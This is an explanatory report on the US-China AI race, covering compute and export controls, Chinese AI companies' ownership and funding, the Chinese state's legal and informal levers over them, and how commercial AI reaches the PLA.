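# Chinese AI companies, the Chinese state and American assessments of the AI race

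## What are China and the United States competing over in AI?

Companies in China and the United States build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. In both countries most of these companies are commercial, but both governments regard the outcome of their competition as a matter of national power, and the US government increasingly treats the Chinese companies as arms of the Chinese state.

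American officials had been watching the gap between the two countries in AI for years when DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released a cheap and strong model named R1 in January 2025. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, told the chamber that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall the speech and ask how real the race is. Their question is fair, partly because a race has one finishing line, but people who call a country "ahead in AI" may mean that it has the most capable models, the most computing power, the widest use of AI in the economy, or the best use of AI by the armed forces.

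### Four meanings of "ahead"

Most headlines concern models, the trained programs inside AI products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. American companies lead in models. Dan Wang, a writer on China, calls the lead undisputed in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). But estimates of the capability lag, the time between an American model's release and that of a Chinese model that performs as well, range from a few weeks to nine months. Rankings shift with every release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because American companies had released newer models.

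Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. The American lead in compute is larger than the lead in models and easier to measure. Wang puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. Kyle Chan told Congress that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*).

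The gap is even wider in chip production. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese companies nonetheless have a seventh of America's compute, partly because much of their computing still runs on American hardware that they bought, smuggled in or rent in data centres outside China. Domestic chips made up about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan gives.

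That dependence gives force to export controls, which forbid companies to supply certain goods or services to certain foreign customers without a government licence. Washington introduced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. As CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, the real target was AI, since the most advanced systems need enormous numbers of chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted the renting of American compute in overseas data centres, which until then had been a legal way round the ban. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how such choices affect the American advantage in compute. With strict enforcement and no more licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the advantage would reach twelve to one in 2027. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud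 providers, it would peak at seven to one in 2027 and fall to five or three to one by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes.

China has the advantage in electricity, which data centres use in large amounts. According to Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. Without enough chips, however, China cannot for now make full use of this advantage to train AI models.

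Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones, given China's shortage of compute. Chan credits more efficient model designs, smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that distils a rival's model sends it hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and trains on the answers. Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that this can replace a significant part of a very expensive training process at almost no cost. American developers' terms of service forbid it, and the White House has accused Chinese companies of doing it on a massive scale. Chan takes the charge seriously but doubts that distillation explains all of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories publish techniques that American researchers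 recognise as genuine innovations.

Neither country clearly leads on the third meaning, use in the economy. Chinese policy puts great weight on it. Chan describes Beijing's aim as spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices rather than reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like ability across all kinds of tasks. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI use contradict each other. In one from July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found that use was about equally widespread in Greater China and North America. Both surveys are old by the standards of this field.

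Abroad, developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, but American companies earn far more from theirs.

Public evidence is not enough to rank the two countries' military use of AI. Armies do not publish test scores, and a drone programme that looks impressive on parade may work badly under jamming. Paul Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, expects that the United States will not have the kind of advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, because the technology is cheap and spreads quickly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes Beijing as deploying autonomous drones quickly. It also cites the American government's 2026 threat assessment, according to which China has a coordinated national strategy to become the most influential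 AI power by 2030. Such a goal is weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, can do today.

Which of the four matters most depends on how AI will develop, which is uncertain. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If that process soon runs without human help and gives the front-runner a decisive lead, models and compute are nearly all that matters, and being a few months ahead could decide the competition. If its effects arrive gradually, a country that is half a year behind but uses AI in every factory may do very well. Chan, looking at the Chinese side, similarly argues that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI, but that China is competing in other areas.

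### The companies

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees three American companies competing at the frontier: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. The companies fund this work with investors' money and profits from older businesses. The leading companies mostly keep their models closed, meaning customers pay to use them over the internet but never get a copy.

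Gul counts dozens of companies in China that make competitive models. They include Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and Xiaomi, which is better known for phones. Seven companies matter most for what follows.

| Company | Main AI products | Ownership and money | How it makes money from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen models | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong; income from online shopping and cloud computing | Rents out computing power and models; gives many Qwen models away to draw in users |
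| DeepSeek | V and R series | Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for it until 2026; outside investors since | Free models and low-priced access |
| Moonshot | Kimi models | Start-up with venture capital, some of it from Alibaba | Free models and paid access |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM models | Spin-off from Tsinghua University, a state university; later sold shares to the public | Free models, paid access and work for business customers |
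| ByteDance | Doubao assistant, Seedance video generator | Private company; income mostly from advertising in its apps, such as Douyin, the Chinese TikTok | AI features in its own apps, and paid access |
| Baidu | Ernie models | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong; income from its search engine | AI in search, and cloud services |
| Huawei | Ascend chips | Unlisted; the company says its employees own it; income from telecoms equipment and phones | Sells chips and large computing systems |

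The free models in the table are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). Giving away an expensive product makes commercial sense for a company that entered the market late, has little compute to rent out and wants developers around the world to build on its work. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concludes in *Two Loops* (2026) that permissive licences and low prices are speeding up the global uptake of Chinese AI. But open-weight models are not always cheap to use. McGuire points out that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and that Moonshot charges more for access to it than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

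Liang launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he ran that used AI to trade shares. In an interview cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Liang said the fund went from 100 graphics chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019. Later, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, could match its stock.

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang personally put in a controlling share and that the largest outside backers were Tencent, an internet company, and CATL, a battery maker. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in a second round in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful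 state-backed institutions. According to figures relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* used registration records in November to confirm that the two telecoms companies had invested. The state's stake in DeepSeek is smaller than 27%, because that figure covers only the money raised in the second round.

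### When does a company's success count as its government's?

A commercial AI model can also be a military resource. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers' complaints, and an intelligence service could use the same kind of model to sort intercepted messages. If the model's weights are public, the service could do this without the maker's consent or knowledge. Commercial and military uses also overlap in the United States, where the Modern War Institute at West Point expects many military capabilities to depend on models in data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own.

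Anyone who compares the two countries therefore has to decide whether to count a Chinese company's advances as the state's. Suppose Moonshot releases a model as good as the best American one. If the Chinese government can use that model and the engineers who built it whenever it likes, the release adds to the state's power. If Moonshot is mainly competing with Alibaba and DeepSeek for customers, the release is a commercial development, and counting it toward the state's power credits the government with something it may not be able to use.

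American discussion often makes this choice without stating it. Chan gave evidence on distillation by "several Chinese AI labs" at a congressional hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". An Anthropic essay on who will lead in AI in 2028 urges America not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up". The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, but those catching up are primarily Anthropic's commercial competitors. Both phrasings may be justified. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to share technology, people and resources between civilian and military organisations, and the Pentagon keeps a public list of "Chinese military companies", the 1260H list. But only evidence about particular companies can justify these phrasings, and that evidence can be grouped under three questions.

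Shareholdings are an incomplete measure of how close Chinese AI companies are to the state. DeepSeek released R1 and previewed its successor, V4, before any outside investor had put money in, so state capital cannot explain either model. A government can also have power over a company in which it owns no shares. Wang remarks that the heads of Chinese laboratories cannot forget what the state did to Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, in the regulatory campaign that began in 2020.

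The closeness, real or supposed, between Chinese AI companies and the state can push American assessments, meaning public or official judgments of how Chinese technology compares with American, in more than one direction. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent work under heavy government oversight and that China has models it does not make public, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Read literally, his statement supports more uncertainty in estimates of the gap, though a reader already worried about China will probably take it to mean that the gap is smaller.

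Some assessments of the AI race may have been right about what would happen but wrong about how soon. Others may have credited a rival with too little, or with more than it had then or has reached since. In late 2022 some experts put the American lead in AI at three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Little more than two years later, after the release of R1, the estimates were in months.

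## How can the Chinese state direct a private AI company?

Beijing's power over private AI companies comes less from shareholdings than from laws, regulators with wide discretion, Communist Party organisations inside companies, and the memory of what happened to businesses that displeased the leadership. The public record of these powers is uneven because the authorities publish decisions to fine a company or block a sale, but a request from an intelligence officer normally leaves nothing that an outsider can check.

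### The intelligence law and its readers

Americans who describe Chinese companies as arms of the state usually point first to the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services invoke that duty in particular cases by requiring any organisation or citizen "to give necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as the legal information site China Justice Observer summarises it. Military intelligence also has this power. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, only the Central Military Commission, which commands the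 PLA, directs the military's intelligence bodies.

Lawyers disagree about how much help China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to give. Within weeks of the law's passage, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read it broadly and called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". On this reading, the law sets no end point for help, excludes no kind of help, and assigns no court to decide whether a request is "necessary".

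The best-known statement of the narrower reading is a declaration by two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, which Huawei submitted to the US telecoms regulator in 2018. The lawyers relied on wording that the broad reading leaves out: cooperation has to be in accordance with the law, and Article 8 tells the intelligence services to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. They also pointed out that no article authorises the services to make a manufacturer plant a back door in its products. People who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, unless the act is a crime, but there is no specific penalty for a company that simply declines to help.

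Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the two lawyers should have asked whether anything would stop the government from demanding more than the statute allows. He saw no Chinese court or other institution that would. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese legislation into English, reads the text narrowly but reaches a similar practical conclusion. In his view, the law does not let the government demand whatever it wants, but it also matters less than its critics suppose, because the Party's power over companies does not depend on it.

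The history supports Daum. The *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), translated by DigiChina, had already obliged organisations to give the security and military authorities necessary support and assistance. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) judged that the intelligence law was partly an attempt to catch up, consolidating practices and structures that other countries had built decades earlier. Repealing Article 7 would leave a Chinese AI company in much the same position.

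No Chinese company is known to have challenged the state the way some American companies have challenged their government. Yahoo contested an order for its users' data before a secret court and lost in 2008, and Apple publicly declined to help the FBI unlock an iPhone in 2016. But some Chinese companies have refused more quietly. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, were refusing to hand their customers' loan data to a credit bureau backed by the central bank. Ant began to supply the central bank with such data only in 2021, after regulators had halted its stock-market listing. So a large company can refuse a civilian agency for a while, at least on a matter of money. This does not show that it could refuse the Ministry of State Security or the PLA, and the secrecy duty in Article 7 would normally keep both refusal and compliance out of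 public view.

### Data laws and the registration of models

Other statutes matter more from day to day. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires telecoms and internet companies to help investigators of espionage under Article 41. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data that the police or state security need for a national security case, and sets fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for refusing. NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence centre, concluded that such laws give Beijing broader legal grounds to access and control data that American firms hold in China. Secrecy rules add to the uncertainty. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025), they now also cover "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

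Regulators have enforced these laws strictly. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for data violations, a year after Didi listed in New York. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates technology companies and has defence-industry duties, disciplined Alibaba's cloud division in 2021 over its handling of a flaw in the Log4j software.

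A duty to hand over data covers only data that a company has. DeepSeek has the conversations of people who use its own app, and Chinese authorities could demand them. If an American hospital downloads an open-weight DeepSeek model and runs it on its own machines, DeepSeek has no data from the hospital to hand over.

Registration gives the state some control over the models themselves. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion. The company tests its model against a long list of forbidden content, which begins with incitement to subvert state power, and officials also question the model directly. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

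This is the most routine form of state direction in Chinese AI, and it visibly affects what the products will discuss. But it applies only to services for the public in China, not to research, internal tools or products sold only abroad, and nobody can enforce it on a copy of the weights in another country. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the political questions the original avoids.

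### Golden shares, funds and cheap compute

A golden share is a small state shareholding, often 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021, a company owned by several state bodies, including a fund under the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. It paid about 2 million yuan, very little for a business of that size, and received one of three board seats, which went to an official with a background in internet regulation. State investors took a similar stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo in 2020 and in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in early 2023.

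All three businesses carry news or video, and the state seems to have taken the stakes to control content. ByteDance has maintained that the stake does not affect its operations outside China. The state's director has only one of three votes, but hardly needs a majority when speaking for the regulator. Golden shares therefore show that the state wants a seat on the boards of companies that shape public opinion. They are poor evidence about who decides how ByteDance trains its models, and no public record shows the state's director intervening in that decision.

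The state finances AI on a much larger scale. In January 2025, state investors registered a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and Bank of China promised the industry at least 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) of financing over five years. The bank's total covers loans, bonds, equity and insurance for every kind of AI business, and most of it is credit that borrowers must repay.

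Cities invest too, often to attract an industry. In March 2025, funds backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu. State investors also joined DeepSeek's 2026 funding rounds, but Liang kept control.

Local governments also subsidise compute. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that companies could spend on computing time. Later that year the Financial Times reported that several provinces were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by as much as half, on condition that the centres used Chinese chips. These chips use more power for the same work, so the discount steers companies towards them by offsetting the cost of the extra electricity. How much influence subsidies give the state depends on the company. Alibaba can refuse them because it has its own profits to invest, but a start-up that cannot get enough chips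 has much less choice.

### Party committees

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and company law requires the company to provide the conditions for its activities. According to official figures, 73% of private companies had one by the end of 2017. Large technology companies have Party committees with many branches under them.

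ByteDance is a documented case of what the Party expects from private companies. In April 2018 regulators closed its popular joke-sharing app for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for straying from socialist core values and promised to strengthen the company's Party work and expand its staff of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. But a regulator outside the company had ordered the closure, and the company's Party committee figured only in the changes Zhang promised afterward.

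In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. The Party's constitution gives committees in private companies a weaker role: they see that the company follows the law and Party policy, lead the trade union and promote the "healthy development" of the business. Where the company's own managers run the committee, they may use it to reach officials as much as officials use it to reach the company. There is no published account of a committee in an AI company overruling the management on what to train or whom to serve. Committees may well report on what happens inside the company, which would be useful to the state even if they never gave an instruction.

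### Punishment and favour

In October 2020 Alibaba's Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant was then days away from raising more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 2 November four agencies summoned Ma and Ant's managers, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The following April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), equal to 4% of its domestic sales in 2019, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Alibaba accepted the penalty without publicly contesting it. Ma largely disappeared from public life and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

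Regulators had legitimate grounds for concern in both cases, though they may also have had other motives. Ant arranged huge volumes of consumer loans but kept only about 2% on its own books, leaving banks with nearly all the risk, which could have worried a regulator anywhere. Exclusive dealing by a dominant platform is an antitrust offence in many countries. But the timing alarmed other founders, as did the fact that a listing regulators had already approved could disappear within a day.

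The leadership publicly reversed course on 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when Xi Jinping received private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also attended. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was not seen there, and Baidu's shares fell about 7% that day, which suggests how much investors value official favour. A law to promote the private economy followed in April.

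The state can use fear to control a whole industry at once, and after making an example of one person it does not need to issue formal orders to the rest. The treatment of Ma taught executives to avoid criticising regulators and to profess support for national goals, but it could not direct what an engineer at Moonshot builds. The campaign also frightened investors away from the companies on which Beijing's hopes for AI now depend, and officials have had good reason not to repeat it on that scale.

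### Orders on travel, chips and sales

Since 2025 the government has instructed AI companies more directly. In all three areas that reporters have covered closely, the aim has been to keep something in China or out of it.

China has tightened travel controls in steps. Some engineers have long had to report foreign trips, and in 2025 authorities advised leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026, certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. State enterprises have held their executives' passports for years. The 2026 controls were new because they covered private companies and selected people by their importance to the country, regardless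 of rank or employer. In September the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the rule now extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

The published law is narrower than this reported practice. New exit rules, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the commerce ministry and other departments may bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, stress that a violation has to come first and that a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough. Anyone barred is entitled to written notice of the grounds and the available remedies, except in matters of national security or a criminal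 investigation, which could include many AI cases. The article sets no fixed term for this kind of ban, but the two other kinds it covers last from six months to three years.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, engineers who have violated nothing already need permission to leave, so officials are relying on some other authority or on the expectation that nobody will object. The scale of this practice is unknown. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how Beijing applies the new rules' wide remit only once there are cases.

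In September 2025 China's internet regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The regulator published no rule, and the scope of the ban was unclear at first. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carried a correction after the Financial Times withdrew its statement that the order covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips.

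A year later the government was leaning towards allowing purchases of Nvidia chips. MIIT asked companies how many of a newer workstation chip, the RTX PRO 5500, they wanted to buy, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. In *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Liu connected the shift with the companies' shortage of compute for chatbots and agents. Nvidia's spokesperson, quoted in *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), complained of both American export controls and "China's own limits on US imports".

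Beijing can evidently stop a purchase with a phone call, but it cannot produce replacement chips at will. Outsiders also have trouble telling which government has caused a change. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 although Washington had approved the sales. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that three of China's largest buyers were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers because of American restrictions. A Chinese company that buys Huawei's chips may be obeying Beijing, adapting to American restrictions, or both.

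The sale of Manus is the fullest example of a direct order. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version, and in mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the commission's security review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement,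 which Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reproduces, is one sentence long and does not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out.

A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, reconstructs the reasoning that let China forbid an American company to buy a Singaporean one. The order concerned the "Manus project" rather than the shares of a particular company, so the office could treat the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. Chinese law counts indirect investment as foreign investment, and the review covers key technologies over which a foreigner would gain actual control. By this reasoning, once the office had found that the project originated in China, being registered in Singapore no longer protected the company.

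Chinese authorities said the deal broke unspecified laws on outbound investment, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Chambers analysis finds that the authorities had listed those laws only as matters to assess, and that the security review alone decided the case. Xinhua's text supports the Chambers analysis.

Manus could not appeal, because security review decisions are final under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law and no court may hear a challenge. Before a decision, a party can bargain by consulting the office, changing its plans or accepting conditions, and the lawyer thinks the prohibition probably followed a failed negotiation. Manus would have been in the weaker position, because two founders could not leave the country. In August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again.

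*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) compares the review with the American committee that screens foreign investment, which also has broad discretion and looks beyond a company's legal form. The comparison is reasonable for the power to block a sale. Beijing has since widened its powers through rules that took effect on 1 July 2026. They let the government unwind completed overseas deals and forbid companies to move restricted technology abroad by sending their engineers there. According to the law firm Withers, the securities regulator is also steering companies away from offshore holding structures and towards listing their Chinese entities directly in Hong Kong. A direct listing keeps the listed company itself under Chinese law.

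### Where companies go their own way

Manus had tried to leave China, and Fortune (2026) describes Singapore as a popular destination for Chinese companies seeking distance from the country. Such moves suggest that founders don't see their interests as the same as Beijing's. Alibaba and ByteDance lined up large orders for Nvidia chips while officials were urging them to buy Chinese ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but after persistent technical failures it went back to Nvidia's for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. DeepSeek seems to have been trying to please officials while still getting a working product.

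Companies also sometimes defy regulators in their ordinary business. In 2025 the market regulator repeatedly summoned Alibaba, Meituan and JD.com to demand that they end their food delivery price war, but they kept spending billions on discounts for months. According to InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, the internet regulator was examining in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, two companies that Americans regard as national champions were sending Chinese users' data to an American competitor, and the Chinese government had to investigate to find this out.

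None of this shows that a company could resist an order the leadership cared about, and Ant, Didi and Manus all gave way. But the documented orders are overwhelmingly prohibitions, against listing shares, selling, travelling, buying certain chips or publishing certain answers. There is much less evidence that the state has compelled a private AI company to do a specific piece of work for it, such as handing over foreign users' data or building a tool for the security services. Secrecy must be part of the reason. Compulsion may also often be unnecessary, because a ministry or the PLA can find a willing bidder for a contract.

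A 2024 American law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. When ByteDance challenged the law in court, the government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States, though it maintained that ByteDance had acted on Chinese demands to censor content elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, holding that the government could reasonably infer that China might use its relationship with ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so. That standard is defensible for a law meant to prevent future harm, but evidence that China could direct a company does not establish that the company is already acting for the state.

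## How does commercial AI reach the Chinese military?

Commercial AI reaches the PLA mainly through free downloads and ordinary purchasing. There is much less public evidence that the makers of China's leading models themselves work for the military. Even so, American officials often cite China's policy of military-civil fusion as if it were evidence of what a particular company does.

### The policy of military-civil fusion

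Chinese leaders have tried to connect the defence and civilian sectors since the end of the Mao era. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) begins the history in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the defence industry more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007 with the added aim of letting the PLA draw on the technology and money of a civilian economy that had by then grown enormously.

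Xi Jinping declared military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and two years later he became chair of a new Party commission to oversee it. For AI, the main text is the State Council's development plan of July 2017. It calls for research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry to coordinate regularly, share research facilities, and adapt civilian research for military use and military research for civilian use. It also calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. The plan assigns tasks to government bodies and does not oblige any company to hand over its technology.

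The policy is so broad that it is hard to say who takes part in it. Weinstein (2021), then an analyst at Georgetown University, described it to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission as "a holistic approach to national development". American officials have often described it less carefully. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told technology executives in California that Chinese law forced companies and researchers to share their technology with the military.

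In a 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that Americans who made such claims were mistaking an ambition for a finished system. They considered the underlying concerns legitimate, because Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But the Trump administration had tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an "active" participant in military-civil fusion, and had produced little evidence of harm to national security. China's national campaign to join the civilian and military sectors also supports their argument, because the government would hardly need it if the two already worked as one.

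Their argument was about accuracy, and Kania did not consider the policy harmless. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told the same commission that fusion was an important part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with the United States and eventually surpass it.

Military-civil fusion has had mixed results so far. McFaul and colleagues find that private companies still face high barriers, especially in major weapons systems, and they cannot tell whether the policy explains the new suppliers in their data. Seventy-three of the private suppliers were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting the policy, but technology companies of every kind were multiplying in China at the time.

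Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less. Asia Times notes that the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention it, though the plan keeps related aims such as "integrated national strategies". In *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, sees the same plan as a sign of growing commitment to the policy. The PLA's purchases support the view that only the vocabulary has changed. The PLA published 1,249 notices of AI-related contract awards between May and December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023.

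### Who sells AI to the PLA

Those numbers come from data that McFaul and colleagues assembled at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 public notices from 2023 and 2024 that named the winner of an AI-related military contract. They searched for notices by keyword, then classified each one with both a second set of keywords and an OpenAI model. A person decided when the two disagreed. They defined AI broadly, so the data cover drones, virtual-reality trainers and data processing as well as language models.

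1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

| Supplier | Contracts won | Total value, where published | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
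| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their average contract and the share of their notices that give no price.)

Private companies, in this loose sense, made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won almost half of the contracts, but state-owned enterprises took 63% of the published value. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push*, uses the CSET figures to argue that private firms "are doing most of the delivering", which fits their share of the suppliers but not their share of the published value. All the notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is small compared with China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year.

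The organisations that won the most contracts have long worked in Chinese defence. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, won 114 in total. Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

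The leading private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one to develop a system for processing and translating speech. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known speech recognition company, and iFlytek executives backed the new owners. Most other private suppliers are young and small. Only five of the 338 suppliers are headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. But the data end in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so they provide little evidence about the PLA's demand for the models that now worry US policymakers.

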